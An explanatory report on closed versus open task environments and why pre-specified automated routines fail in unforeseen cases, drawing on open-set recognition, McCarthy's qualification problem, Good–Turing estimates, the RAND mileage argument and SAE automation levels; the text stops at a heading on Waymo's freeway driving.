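# Closed and Open Environments and the Limits of Fully Automated Decision-Making

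## What makes a task environment closed or open

Fully automated decision-making means that a machine decides and acts without any person or other authority being able to step in before the action takes effect. A chess program on a server and a filter that deletes junk mail before anybody sees it both work this way. The process is still fully automated if someone watching a screen learns of the action only afterwards. How well it works depends heavily on the machine's environment, and economists, psychologists, management theorists and AI researchers have all drawn roughly the same distinction between two kinds. An environment is closed if the machine's designers could foresee everything that might happen in it, and open if things can happen that they did not foresee.

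The *task environment* of a system is everything outside the system that affects whether its decisions turn out well. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025), a study of learning programs whose surroundings suddenly change, counts every aspect of the problem except the agent's decision-making model as environment. (An *agent* is any program or machine that chooses actions.) Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, include even the agent's sensors in the environment, so a dirty camera lens is part of a self-driving car's task environment. This is useful because a lens, like a road, can change in ways the designers never considered.

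The *specification* is the set of situations, actions, outcomes and goals that the designers built or trained the system to handle. A *pre-specified routine* is a mapping from situations to actions that stays fixed during use. This includes both rules that people wrote and mappings that a training process produced from data.

In a *closed environment*, the designers specify all the possible situations, actions, outcomes and rules in advance, and these stay fixed. An *open environment* can produce situations, outcomes or rule changes that the designers did not specify. A *novel situation* for a system is one that the system's specification does not cover.

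In a closed environment, the designers can do all the thinking beforehand. A person overseeing the routine might still catch a mistake in it, but could not know anything the designers had no chance to consider. In an open environment, that person might know something the designers could not have considered, and full automation removes the opportunity to ask them.

### Six tests for closedness

The first test of whether a task environment is closed is whether its designers can list every situation that could arise. Chess passes because its rules generate every legal position, though nobody has written them all down. A list can fail by leaving situations out, or by being so coarse that different situations share an entry. *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making* (Sokol, Fackler and Vogt, 2025) describes two patients, one getting worse and one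 recovering, whose recorded data coincide at a single moment. A model that works from that snapshot gives both the same prediction, although one is ready to go home and the other will soon need critical care.

The designers must also know what the system can do and what each action leads to. *Efficient Adaptation* separates the conditions under which an action is possible from the effects it has. A robot's routine can be wrong about either. For example, a door that used to open at a push may now be locked, or it may still open but set off an alarm.

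For an environment to be closed, its rules also have to stay the same. If they change, a description that was complete and accurate when written can become false. *Open-world Machine Learning* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) states that most machine learning assumes this stability. It defines the field's closed-world assumption as a stationary environment plus a model that nobody changes after deployment. One of its examples is a program trained on existing lung data that is then used on COVID-19 cases.

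A fourth test is whether the goal can be fully stated. In chess the only goal is checkmate, but people can state the goals of most jobs only in part. Alex's Notes, a set of study notes on Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook, give the example of a personal assistant that has to learn its owner's preferences on the job. Sokol and colleagues call tasks "unstructured" when they have no universally accepted solution because the answer depends on individual preferences. A machine can cause harm on such tasks even when it does exactly what its stated goal requires.

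An environment with an opponent can still be closed. A chess grandmaster may surprise a program, but only with moves that the program's rules already contain. The environment is open if anyone can act outside the rules or change them, whether or not they mean harm. *A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments* (2023) classes any other entity with goal-oriented behaviour as an agent, and treats new kinds of agent as a source of novelty alongside new kinds of object. A hostile agent is worse than a merely unfamiliar one because it looks for whatever the specification left out.

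The sixth and final test is whether something enforces the boundary. A designer can pass the first five on paper by describing a tidy world, but something must also keep the real world consistent with that description. A chess server does this by rejecting illegal moves. Traffic law makes illegal moves punishable but doesn't prevent them, so a car whose routine assumes that nobody will make one can still encounter one.

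| Test | Chess on a server | Fenced warehouse | City street | Company network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All situations listed? | Yes; the rules generate every position | Nearly; a burst carton may be missing | No | No; staff keep adding devices and software |
| Actions and outcomes known? | Yes | Mostly; a load can shift | Partly; a horn may stop a pedestrian or startle one | Partly; blocking one machine can halt a service elsewhere |
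| Rules stable? | Yes | Until the operator changes the layout | No; roadworks, new laws, new vehicles | No; updates change them |
| Goal stated completely? | Yes | Largely: move the goods, hit nobody | No; safety, speed and courtesy conflict | No; security conflicts with keeping the business running |
| No opponent able to change the rules? | Yes; the opponent has only legal moves | Yes, barring sabotage | Mostly; few people on a street are hostile | No; intruders work outside the rules on purpose |
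| Boundary enforced? | Yes, by the server | Yes, while fence and gate locks hold | No | Partly; firewalls have gaps |

Several answers in the warehouse column depend on the one in the last row, and they would change if the gate were left open and a child wandered in. Even chess counts as closed only while the task is to choose moves. The server that runs the game is on a network, and keeping it running is a different task with a much less closed environment.

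### The formal statement

Write the designers' model as four things, (*S*, *A*, *T*, *L*):

- *S* is the set of situations that can arise.
- *A* is the set of actions that the system can take.
- *T* is the transition rule. For each situation *s* and action *a*, *T*(*s*, *a*) gives the situations that can follow, with their probabilities where the designers know them.
- *L* is the loss. *L*(*s*, *a*) is a number for how bad it is to take action *a* in situation *s*.

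A pre-specified routine is a function π from *S* to *A*. Where the probabilities are available, the designers look for the π that makes the expected sum of losses small when situations follow one another according to *T*. All of that calculation happens inside the model. The environment is open, relative to this model, if any of three things can happen during use:

1. Reality reaches a situation outside *S*. The routine has no entry for it, or treats it as something else.
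2. The real transition rule *T′* differs from *T* for some situation and action. The routine has an entry, but the action leads somewhere the designers did not expect.
3. The real loss *L′* differs from *L*, typically because *L* omits a harm. The routine can then run exactly as planned and the result is still bad.

In ASDNews' *Teaching AI Systems to Adapt to Dynamic Environments* (2019), Ted Senator, a programme manager at DARPA (the research agency of the US Department of Defense), gives examples of how the rules of chess might change in the middle of a game. The board might grow, which adds positions to *S*. Rooks might start to move like bishops, which changes *T*. Or the goal might become capturing all the opponent's pawns, which changes *L*.

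Published formalisms each cover part of this account. *RAPid-Learn* (2022), a method for agents that must recover when a plan breaks down, defines a novelty through sets of new entities, states and operators that share no members with the agent's existing sets. This is mostly the departure from *S*. *NovelGym* (2024), a software testbed, instead describes how one environment *E* is transformed into another, *E′*, and allows for changes in layout, entities, transition dynamics and costs. The third departure is easy to leave out of an experiment. In *Efficient Adaptation*, for instance, the agent's mission stays the same through every change.

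Boult and colleagues come closest to the general statement. Their transition function maps a world state and an action to the next world state, and it may be random. But they add that in many real problems the world changes in ways nobody assumed, so the next state may not be one the function gives. They measure the effect of such a departure by *regret*, which is the loss from the action the agent took minus the loss from the best action available in the actual world. Only someone with access to the true state of the world can compute regret exactly, and only after the event.

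### Open to whom, and how open

Openness depends on the agent as well as the place. *NovelGym* gives the example of flipping a room's layout, which is a novelty to an agent that navigates by a stored layout but may not be to one that measures distances with a laser scanner. It also matters whether the knowledge in question is the agent's or its designer's. *Designing Agents*, a section of David Poole and Alan Mackworth's AI textbook, separates the two and uses the thermostat as the extreme case. The designer may need to know a great deal about heating a house, but the thermostat contains almost none of that knowledge and works well in its niche while being useless elsewhere.

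Boult and colleagues argue that listing the possible surprises cannot, in general, close an open environment, because a set of worlds plus a list of possible transformations between them is by definition one larger closed world. The argument seems right to the extent that the list is complete. It also limits what can be learned from testbeds such as *NovelGym*. Their novelties are new to the agent under test but come from a generator that somebody wrote, so a good score is evidence about how the agent handles surprises that a researcher thought of.

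Openness also comes in degrees, and some of it does no harm. Boult and colleagues tested an agent on CartPole, a standard toy problem in which a program pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The agent looked one step ahead using a simulation with fixed physics, while the researchers changed the physics of the task itself. When they changed the strength of the push, the agent predicted the next state less accurately but balanced the pole as well as before, except at the extremes, where the push was too weak to counter gravity or so strong that it immediately knocked the pole past the limit. The researchers call this surprising. The agent had only two actions to choose from, so it could often choose the right one even when its forecast was wrong.

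*Efficient Adaptation* also considers beneficial changes. It distinguishes "barrier" novelties, which make the best solutions longer, from "shortcut" novelties, which make them shorter on average. After a shortcut novelty, a fixed routine can still work but keep using the longer solution.

How often cases fall outside the specification also matters, and a system that makes more decisions is more likely to meet one. Suppose that one decision in a million falls outside, independently of the others. A system that makes a million decisions then has a chance of 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63 per cent, of meeting at least one such case. This calculation understates the risk, because a rate estimated from past surprises covers only the kinds that have already occurred, and an attacker who finds a gap can make the rare case happen every day.

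### Four things that openness is not

A task environment can be extremely complex and still be closed. A Go board has 361 points, each empty, black or white, which allows 3^361 arrangements, or about 10^172. No computer will ever go through them all, but Go is closed because its rules imply every arrangement in advance. Gigerenzer (2019), in *Axiomatic rationality and ecological rationality*, calls such problems *intractable* and gives the example of a candidate who wants the shortest tour of 50 American cities and faces roughly 3 × 10^62 routes. More computing power or a cleverer shortcut helps with an intractable problem, but not with a case that is missing from the model.

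Randomness does not make an environment open. Nobody can predict the next spin of a roulette wheel, but the specification lists the pockets and their odds, and *T* can include probabilities. The environment becomes open when someone can tamper with the wheel or the table can collapse.

A task environment can be closed even when the agent lacks information about it. In solitaire, the player knows all the rules but cannot see all the cards, so the game is closed but only partly *observable*. Alex's Notes also mention the reverse, a new computer game in which the player sees the whole map but doesn't know what the buttons do. This game is unknown to the player, though for the programmer who wrote it, it is about as closed as an environment can be.

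The term *closed loop* can also cause confusion, because a closed loop can operate in an open environment. In control engineering, a loop is closed when the controller measures the result of its own action and corrects for the error, as a thermostat does when it compares the room's temperature with the setting. This feedback lets the thermostat compensate for an open window without any information about the window, because it responds to the temperature whatever the cause. Feedback does not help if the house is on fire, because the thermostat correctly turns the heating off when the temperature is above the setting but can do nothing about the fire.

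### Where the distinction came from

The economist Frank Knight drew an early version of the distinction between closed and open environments in 1921. He used the word *risk* only for measurable uncertainty, which he considered so different from the unmeasurable kind that it is "not in effect an uncertainty at all" (quoted in Neth and Gigerenzer, 2015, in *Heuristics*). The usual example of measurable uncertainty is insurance, and that of unmeasurable uncertainty is a new line of business.

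Leonard Savage, a founder of modern Bayesian decision theory, put limits on his own theory in 1954. As Gigerenzer (2019) reconstructs it, the theory applies to a *small world*, which has an exhaustive set *S* of future states and an exhaustive set *C* of consequences, with no overlap between the members of each set. To follow the proverb "look before you leap" completely, a person would have to choose one policy for their entire life, considering every possible state of the world. Savage called that "utterly ridiculous" and added that people could not even plan a picnic or play a game of chess that way.

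Herbert Simon, who worked on both management and early AI, sorted managers' decisions in 1960 into *programmed* ones, which are routine enough for an organisation to have a procedure, and *non-programmed* ones, which are new and ill-structured. In 1978 the computer scientist Raymond Reiter named the *closed-world assumption*, a rule that treats a statement as false if it is not in a database and does not follow from it. This is sensible for an airline timetable, since a flight that is not listed does not exist. The phrase later took on a related meaning in machine learning, where it means that the test data has the same classes as the training data. Zhu and colleagues write this condition as an equation. In an open world, the test data also has classes that were not in the training data.

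Gigerenzer (2023), in *Psychological AI*, applies the distinction to where algorithms succeed. His *stable-world principle* holds that complex algorithms do best in "well-defined, stable situations" with plenty of data, while human intelligence evolved to deal with uncertainty, whether data are plentiful or scarce. His main example is Google Flu Trends, which predicted flu-related doctor visits from search queries. Google's engineers trained it on data from 2003 to 2007, from which it learned that flu is high in winter. In spring 2009 swine flu arrived outside the usual season, and the program's predictions were too low for months. From 2007 to 2015 its average error was 20 per cent, compared with 9 per cent for a rule that repeated the previous week's figure.

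This is a good example of a changed *T*, but rather weak evidence for a general principle. In a later forecasting comparison that Gigerenzer also reports, the simple rule was competitive one or two weeks ahead, but a neural network beat it at three or four. More recent systems that learn and reason have cast further doubt on the claim.

DARPA made the distinction a research target in February 2019 with a programme called SAIL-ON, the Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty. According to Senator, a system would have to recognise that the world has changed, work out how, adapt its response, and then update its model of the world. *NovPhy* (2023), a testbed for physical reasoning, uses the hierarchy of novelties that the programme's working group drew up: objects, agents, actions, relations, interactions, environments, goals and events.

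These distinctions overlap but are not the same, as chess shows. Savage put chess outside his small worlds because nobody can go through all its states, but it is closed on the definitions used here. In *The rationality wars*, Gigerenzer (2024) separates well-defined problems that are intractable, such as chess, from ill-defined ones, such as launching a new product. Only the ill-defined problems are open in the sense used here.

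Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty is a different one, since it concerns probabilities. If an urn holds red and black balls in an unknown mixture, the risk of drawing either colour can't be measured, but all the possible outcomes are known. Simon's distinction between programmed and nonprogrammed decisions concerns the organisation more than the world, since a firm may have a pre-specified routine for an open environment. Reiter's closed-world assumption concerns what to infer when a fact is missing from the records, and it gives wrong answers whenever the records are incomplete, even if the world is stable.

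Researchers define novelty differently. *NovPhy* reports that SAIL-ON defines it as a violation of the assumptions in an agent's model, whereas the AI researcher Pat Langley describes it as a transformation of elements in the environment. A flipped room is novel for every agent under Langley's definition, but under SAIL-ON's, which matches the usage here, it is novel only for agents whose assumptions it violates.

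## How a pre-specified routine fails on a case nobody specified

A pre-specified routine turns whatever its sensors deliver into an action, in a novel situation just as in a familiar one. The action may happen to be right. To see how it can go wrong, suppose that a hospital has a small robot that carries medicines between wards on a tall rack. As the robot moves along a corridor, it repeats four steps many times a second:

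1. *Observe.* A laser scanner at shin height measures the distance to whatever is ahead.
2. *Classify.* A program trained on labelled scans sorts any obstacle into one of three classes: person, trolley or wall.
3. *Look up.* A table gives the action for that class. The robot waits for a person, steers round a trolley and turns at a wall.
4. *Act.* The robot sends the command to its motors and brakes.

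The robot completes all four steps in each of the failures below, so nothing in its log need distinguish them from a normal trip.

### What the sensors miss

Decorators have laid a plank across two stepladders, a metre above the floor. The robot's scanner beam passes under it, so the robot detects a clear corridor and drives its rack into the plank.

Better classification or better rules would not have helped, because the scanner returns the same reading whether the corridor is clear or the plank blocks it, just as the two patients had the same recorded data. Every routine that relies on the scanner therefore does the same thing in both situations, so it either stops when the corridor is clear or drives on when it is blocked.

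The hospital can fit a second scanner at chest height, which deals with planks but not with a smell of gas. Savage's decision theory has the same difficulty. As Gigerenzer explains, a small world describes its states in limited detail, and Savage accepted that analysing a more detailed version might give a different answer. The designers can't tell from their own description whether it is detailed enough, because it doesn't show what they left out.

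### Forced choice

Now a guide dog is lying in the corridor. The scanner detects it, but none of the classifier's three classes is "dog".

A typical classifier gives each class a score, with higher scores for better matches, and converts the scores into probabilities with a formula called *softmax*. If *z*(*c*) is the score of class *c*, its probability is exp(*z*(*c*)) divided by the sum of exp(*z*) over all the classes. The division makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the scores are 4 for trolley, 0 for person and −0.5 for wall. The exponentials are 54.6, 1 and 0.6, which add up to 56.2, so trolley gets a probability of 54.6/56.2, or 97 per cent.

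A real trolley might produce these scores. A dog matches all three classes much less well, so suppose its scores are each 10 lower: −6, −10 and −10.5. Every exponential shrinks by the same factor, which cancels in the division, so "trolley" gets 97 per cent again. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so its output doesn't reflect how good the best match was. The 97 per cent is the probability that the object is a trolley *given that it belongs to one of the three classes*, and a dog doesn't meet that condition.

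A classifier's confidence can even rise as its inputs get stranger. If its scores are weighted sums of the measurements, doubling every measurement doubles every score. Scores of 8, 0 and −1 give "trolley" a confidence of 99.95 per cent. Zhu and colleagues describe a general pattern in which models built on the closed-world assumption are overconfident and assign unknown inputs to the classes they were trained on.

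A classifier that takes *d* measurements of an object represents it as a point in a *d*-dimensional *feature space*. According to *Managing the unknown* (2023), a survey of methods for recognising unknown classes, conventional classifiers divide this whole space among the known classes, so even a point very far from all the training data is assigned to one of them. *Toward Open Set Recognition* (Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, 2013) illustrates this with a classifier that learns to separate dogs from frogs and birds with a plane. It classifies everything on the dogs' side of the plane as a dog, including a raccoon.

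They call the region far from known data *open space*, and define a quantity that measures how much of it a classifier claims. Let *f*(*x*) be 1 where the classifier assigns the class of interest and 0 elsewhere. Let *O* be the open space, and *S*ₒ a large ball that contains both *O* and the training examples of the class. The *open-space risk* is

*R*ₒ(*f*) = ∫ *f*(*x*) d*x* over *O*, divided by ∫ *f*(*x*) d*x* over *S*ₒ.

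This is the fraction of the space labelled "trolley" that lies far from any trolley in the training data. *Towards Open World Recognition* (Bendale and Boult, 2014) counts a point as far if it is more than a distance *r* from every training example.

Suppose the robot measures only an obstacle's length, on a scale from 0 to 10 metres. The training trolleys fill the range from 0.9 to 1.4 metres, and *r* is 0.1 metres, so everything outside 0.8 to 1.5 metres is open space. If a classifier labels anything longer than 0.8 metres a trolley, that label covers 9.2 metres of the scale, of which 8.5 are open space, so the risk is 92 per cent. If the classifier also has an upper limit of 2 metres, the label covers 1.2 metres, of which 0.5 are open space, and the risk falls to 42 per cent.

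Open-space risk measures territory, not the probability of an accident. The robot with the 92 per cent figure might never meet an obstacle longer than 2 metres. Scheirer and colleagues acknowledge that their formula includes neither the losses from errors nor the prior probabilities of the classes, and that other definitions are possible. The lowest risk is also not always the best. A classifier can bring the risk to zero by accepting only near-copies of its training examples, but it would then reject many real trolleys. Scheirer and colleagues therefore minimise the sum of the open-space risk and a multiple of the error on the training data. Bendale and Boult point out that rejecting every low-confidence answer, which may seem simpler, does not always limit the risk, because a classifier's confidence does not always fall with distance from the known data.

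Scheirer and colleagues also give a formula for how open a recognition task is: 1 − √(2 × training classes / (test classes + target classes)), where the target classes are those the system has to identify. The robot has three training classes and three target classes. Openness is zero if researchers test it on those three alone, 29 per cent with nine test classes, and 90 per cent with 597. The formula works for an experiment, where researchers choose the test classes, but nobody can say how many classes the robot might encounter in a hospital corridor.

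Once the robot has classified the dog as a trolley, it looks up the action for trolleys and steers closely around the dog, which may stand up. Misclassification has also played a part in a real crash. Brookings' *The evolving safety and policy challenges of self-driving cars* reports that an Uber test car that killed a woman pushing a bicycle in 2018 had classified her first as an unknown object, then as a vehicle and then as a bicycle.

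### Conflicting rules and unstated exceptions

Even if the robot senses and classifies everything correctly, it can still fail because of its table of actions. Suppose the table also has a rule to clear the corridor when the fire alarm sounds. If the alarm goes off while people are filling the corridor, one rule requires the robot to wait and another requires it to move.

A programmer who foresees a conflict between two rules can give one of them priority. But 200 rules form 19,900 pairs and about 1.3 million triples. Most of these combinations will never conflict, but someone has to check them to be sure. A routine learned from data has no written rules to check, yet it still responds to an unforeseen combination of circumstances with an action that nobody chose.

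A rule can also fail when no other rule conflicts with it. "Wait for a person" works only if the person moves on. If a patient has collapsed in the corridor, the robot waits beside them, still carrying someone else's medicine, and calls nobody because its table has no entry for a collapsed patient.

In *Circumscription*, the computer scientist John McCarthy called this general difficulty the *qualification problem*. He was trying to express common sense in logical sentences that a program could reason with. A rule such as "a rowboat can be used to cross a river" holds only if the boat has oars and rowlocks that are unbroken and fit each other. McCarthy observed that one can keep adding such qualifications until the rule is almost impossible to apply, and anyone can still think of another.

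In *Missionaries and Cannibals*, a section of the same paper, he imagines giving someone the old puzzle in which six people must cross a river in a boat that holds two. The listener keeps raising possibilities that the puzzle's wording doesn't rule out. He first proposes walking to a bridge upstream and, when told there is no bridge, proposes a helicopter. After hearing the solution, he objects that the boat might leak, and then that a sea monster might swallow it.

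This argument rests on examples, so it isn't a proof. A finite list of exceptions can be complete in a closed environment, as in a chess rulebook, but in an open environment its writer can include only the exceptions they have thought of and can't show that there are no more. Adding the catch-all "unless something prevents it" would ensure that the rule is never false, but McCarthy notes that, taken literally, it means only that a tool works unless it doesn't, and a robot can't act on that unless it can find out whether something is in the way.

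McCarthy's own solution, *circumscription*, is a rule for jumping to conclusions. The program assumes that the only things that can prevent the crossing are those whose existence follows from the facts it has. If nothing in its facts implies a leak, it concludes that the boat is usable, and it withdraws the conclusion if it later learns of one. This lets a program act without an endless list of possible obstacles, but the conclusion is correct only if the program has taken all the relevant facts into account. McCarthy accepts that the assumption is only a "rule of conjecture" in life, though he says it works as a rule of inference in a puzzle, where by convention nothing exists beyond what the puzzle mentions or implies.

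### When an action stops working

A person steps in front of the robot. The scanner detects them, the classifier labels them "person", and the table's entry for "person" is "wait", so the robot brakes. But a cleaner has just mopped the floor, and the robot slides into the person.

Here every decision was correct under the designers' model, but the real transition rule *T′* differed from their *T*. McCarthy's leaking boat is the same kind of case, since rowing no longer gets anyone across. A robot that measures its own speed may detect that it isn't slowing down, but this helps only if it still has time to take another action that works on a wet floor.

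Extra caution, such as making the robot stop whenever it is uncertain, may not cover such cases, because stopping can also fail to have its usual effect. For example, a robot that stops in the path of a fire door may keep the door from closing.

### Why more rules and data leave a gap

After each of these incidents, the hospital can add a sensor, a class or a rule, but it would be useful to know how much is still missing. McCarthy doubted that probabilities could help, because people usually don't even list the possibilities to which they would assign them. That seems right for a puzzle posed once. But if a machine logs many cases, the hospital can estimate the total probability of everything not yet on the list without naming any of it.

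The method comes from I. J. Good and Alan Turing. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) traces their work on it to the breaking of the German Enigma cipher in the Second World War. Suppose that the robot's makers have logged 1,000,000 encounters and sorted them into types, and that 2,000 of them belong to types that occur only once. The *Good–Turing estimate* of the chance that the next encounter is of an unseen type is 2,000/1,000,000, or 0.2 per cent.

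We can see why by removing one encounter from the log at random and comparing it with the rest. Its type will be missing from the rest only if it occurred once in the whole log, and the chance of picking such an encounter is 2,000 in 1,000,000. The chance that the next real encounter will be of a type missing from the log is almost the same, because comparing it with the log is nearly the same test.

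Suppose encounters are independent, and each is of type *i* with probability *p*ᵢ.

- Type *i* is absent from *n* encounters with probability (1 − *p*ᵢ)ⁿ. The chance that the next encounter is of an absent type is therefore, on average, the sum over all types of *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)ⁿ. Statisticians call this chance the *missing mass*.
- In a log of *n* + 1 encounters, type *i* occurs exactly once with probability (*n* + 1)*p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)ⁿ. Any of the *n* + 1 encounters can be the one, and the other *n* must all be something else. Summing over types gives the expected number of types seen once.
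- Dividing the second sum by *n* + 1 gives the first. The expected missing mass after *n* encounters thus equals the expected number of types seen once in *n* + 1 encounters, divided by *n* + 1.

*How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) uses an urn of coloured balls to explain this link to an enlarged sample. Nobody has the enlarged sample, so Good and Turing took the count from the actual log and divided it by *n*.

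The estimate is accurate in absolute terms. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that its worst-case mean squared error is between 0.6080/*n* and 0.6179/*n*. For a million encounters, the typical error is therefore at most about 0.08 percentage points. That is tolerable for an estimate of 0.2 per cent, but it could be about eight times the size of an estimate of 0.01 per cent. *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (2018) reports that the error relative to the true value may never approach zero, however long the log grows, depending on how the probabilities of the rarest types decline.

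More data reduces the missing mass, but often slowly. Under some heavy-tailed distributions, where a great many types are each very rare, the number of types seen once grows roughly with the square root of the number of encounters. A log of 100 million encounters would then have 20,000 such types, and the estimate would be 0.02 per cent. A hundred times as much data would have made the gap ten times smaller. A fleet of robots that has 10,000 encounters a day would meet about two unseen types a day instead of about 20.

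Car makers have a standard procedure of this kind, called Safety of the Intended Function. Engineers look for events that expose a gap in the car's requirements, fix the gap, and add the scenario to a catalogue. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that if these events have a heavy tail, meaning that there are many different kinds and each is rare, finding enough of the unknown hazards may be economically infeasible, even if all the evidence about known hazards suggests that the car is safe.

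Engineers can also create synthetic data for cases they have not encountered. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) separates "known unknowns", which resemble known examples closely enough for a program to work out their labels, from "unknown unknowns", which are all other cases. A trolley seen from a new angle is a known unknown, and software can generate thousands of such examples. The paper says it is less clear how to handle unknown unknowns, but suggests searching near the boundaries of the known classes. Zhu and colleagues similarly note that training a classifier on examples that belong to none of its classes can improve its ability to reject unknown inputs, but that these examples cannot cover everything.

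The Good–Turing estimate also depends on how the log is sorted into types. If the robot's own classifier sorts it, every dog is recorded as a trolley, no type occurs only once, and the estimate is zero. A person sorting the scans would do better but could not separate types that differ only in something the scanner missed. The estimate gives the total probability of the unseen types but does not indicate what they are or whether any of them is dangerous.

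### What a record without failures shows

One can instead count failures directly, whatever their cause. If there have been none, the obvious estimate of the failure rate is zero, which few people would believe after ten trips.

Suppose that each trial fails with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To get an upper bound with 95 per cent confidence, find the *p* at which such a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance:

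(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0.

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which is called the *rule of three*. After 300 trips without a failure, the robot's makers can say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than about 1 in 100 trips fail. The 95 per cent means that if the failure rate were any higher, 300 trips without a failure would happen less than 5 per cent of the time, not that the claim has a 95 per cent probability of being true.

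In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation study, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the same calculation to self-driving cars. American drivers had 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95 per cent confidence that their rate was no worse, self-driving cars would have to drive about 275 million miles (3 divided by the human rate) without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles without a death by 2015. By the rule of three, we can conclude with the same confidence only that its fatality rate was below about 230 per 100 million miles, which is some 200 times the human rate.

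That is the most favourable case, since it assumes no deaths. To estimate the cars' fatality rate to within 20 per cent, the makers would need to observe about 96 deaths. If the rate were the same as for human drivers, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test driving alone cannot demonstrate safety before cars go on sale.

The bound holds only while the trials come from the same conditions. Suppose the cars complete their 275 million miles in a dry climate, and the company then has them drive one mile in every hundred in snow. If they have one fatal crash per 100,000 miles in snow, the overall rate is 0.99 × 1.09 + 0.01 × 1,000, or about 11 deaths per 100 million miles. This is ten times the bound, and the original record is no evidence against it because it includes no driving in snow. New software raises the same problem,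 since the record comes from the old version.

Kalra and Paddock note that most car parts don't need this kind of proof. A laboratory can define and recreate all the conditions in which a curtain air bag has to work, and test it in each one. In this report's terms, the air bag's task environment is nearly closed, so its makers don't have to wait for those conditions to arise in use.

One objection is that the RAND calculation ignores everything known about a car except its mileage. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), a mailing-list post, the reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini argues that nobody would build such a car without many other precautions, and that we should ask how much driving adds to the confidence those precautions justify. He and his colleagues have extended this reasoning to changes in the car or its use. Miles driven before a change can still count as evidence, but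 how much they count depends on an argument that the new conditions resemble the old ones. Strigini also says that strong claims remain hard to prove, and that confidence after safe operation depends heavily on how much confidence was justified beforehand.

### When rare gaps are harmless

The remaining gap may not matter. Many unspecified cases cause no failure, as with the pole-balancing agent that did well with the wrong physics, and many failures do little harm. *Using Machine Learning Safely* describes a "coverage argument" that if the cases that matter for safety are very probably all known, or similar enough to known ones, then errors on the others can be ignored for safety purposes. This is hard to establish because it is a claim about cases nobody has listed. It is most convincing when something other than the list limits the harm. For example, a five-kilogram robot that moves at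 walking pace can't do much damage by collision, whatever it hits.

The reply is sound if the losses are bounded and the failures are independent. Suppose unspecified cases make up 0.2 per cent of encounters and none can cost more than £5 in delay. With 10,000 encounters a day, the expected loss is at most £100 a day, and a hospital that saves more than this on porters may reasonably accept it. Without the £5 limit, a low rate does not ensure a small total loss. A rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is very low for any one journey, but Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, and 32,719 people died on their roads in 2013.

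Independence affects how failures are spread across days, but not their average number. If failures are independent, the hospital has about 20 a day and almost never more than 40. If they have a common cause, such as a new floor polish that confuses every scanner, there might be none for 499 days and then 10,000 in one day. The average is still 20, but the bound on losses may now fail too. A single late delivery costs £5, but a day of nothing but late deliveries leaves wards without medicine. Identical robots are prone to failing together because they all have the same gaps, and an opponent who finds one can use it on every robot at once.

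## Driving on public roads

Traffic law runs to hundreds of pages, but it doesn't determine what is on the road, so even a car that obeyed all of it would have an open task environment. Contractors may close a lane that was open the evening before, and a passing lorry may scatter the cones. A storm may put half a metre of water in an underpass. The driver has to work out what to do in each case, even though the law hasn't changed.

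People also make up rules on the spot. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan points out that drivers wave each other through at stop signs, and that they use nods and gestures to settle whose turn it is when the lights fail or a fallen tree blocks the road.

Police officers directing traffic can override the posted rules, sending cars through a red light or holding them at a green one. Designers can put the written rule "obey the officer" in a specification, but they can't list everything an officer might want. Hogan gives the example of a *traffic break*, in which California Highway Patrol cars switch on their lights and weave slowly across all the lanes of a freeway so that nobody can overtake. This gives crews further along the road time to clear debris or a crash. Hogan didn't know what was happening when he first got caught behind one, but he slowed down and stayed back because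 he guessed that an officer swerving with flashing lights didn't want to be overtaken.

A rule to obey police officers directing traffic doesn't settle what a car should do if the person waving it through a red light isn't an officer, or if a diversion leads onto a road where the car isn't permitted to drive.

### The operational design domain and the SAE levels

Makers of automated vehicles deal with some of this by limiting where and when their vehicles drive. A vehicle's *operational design domain* is the stated conditions under which its makers designed it to work, such as places, road types, speeds, weather and times of day. A shuttle's domain might be one university campus, in daylight, below 15 miles an hour. In California, Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, needs the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to approve its domain. The DMV approved a larger one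 on 21 November 2025, according to Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004*.

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels by who does which part of the work.

| Level | What the system does | Who must handle a situation outside the domain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns the driver or intervenes for a moment | The driver |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | The driver |
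| 2 | Steers and controls speed | The driver, who must watch the road throughout |
| 3 | Does all the driving within its domain | A person in the car, who must take over when the system asks |
| 4 | Does all the driving within its domain | The system, which must bring the car to a safe state, such as a stop, without help |
| 5 | Drives wherever and whenever a person could | The system; its domain leaves out only what no human driver could manage |

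Waymo's robotaxis operate at Level 4, so their passengers can sleep, and the cars often drive empty. The levels describe how the human and the system divide the driving, so a high level doesn't mean that the system drives well.

The scheme works best when the car can detect that it is leaving its domain. A map shows the county line, and sensors can detect heavy rain. But novel situations also arise inside the domain. A freeway in an approved county on a dry night meets every stated condition, even when cones block one lane. If the system doesn't detect anything unusual, nothing prompts it to call on the person at Level 3 or to stop at Level 4. The designers could exclude closed lanes from the domain, but the car would then have to recognise them to avoid them, and if it could do that reliably, there would be less need for the exclusion.

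### Waymo's first year on the freeways

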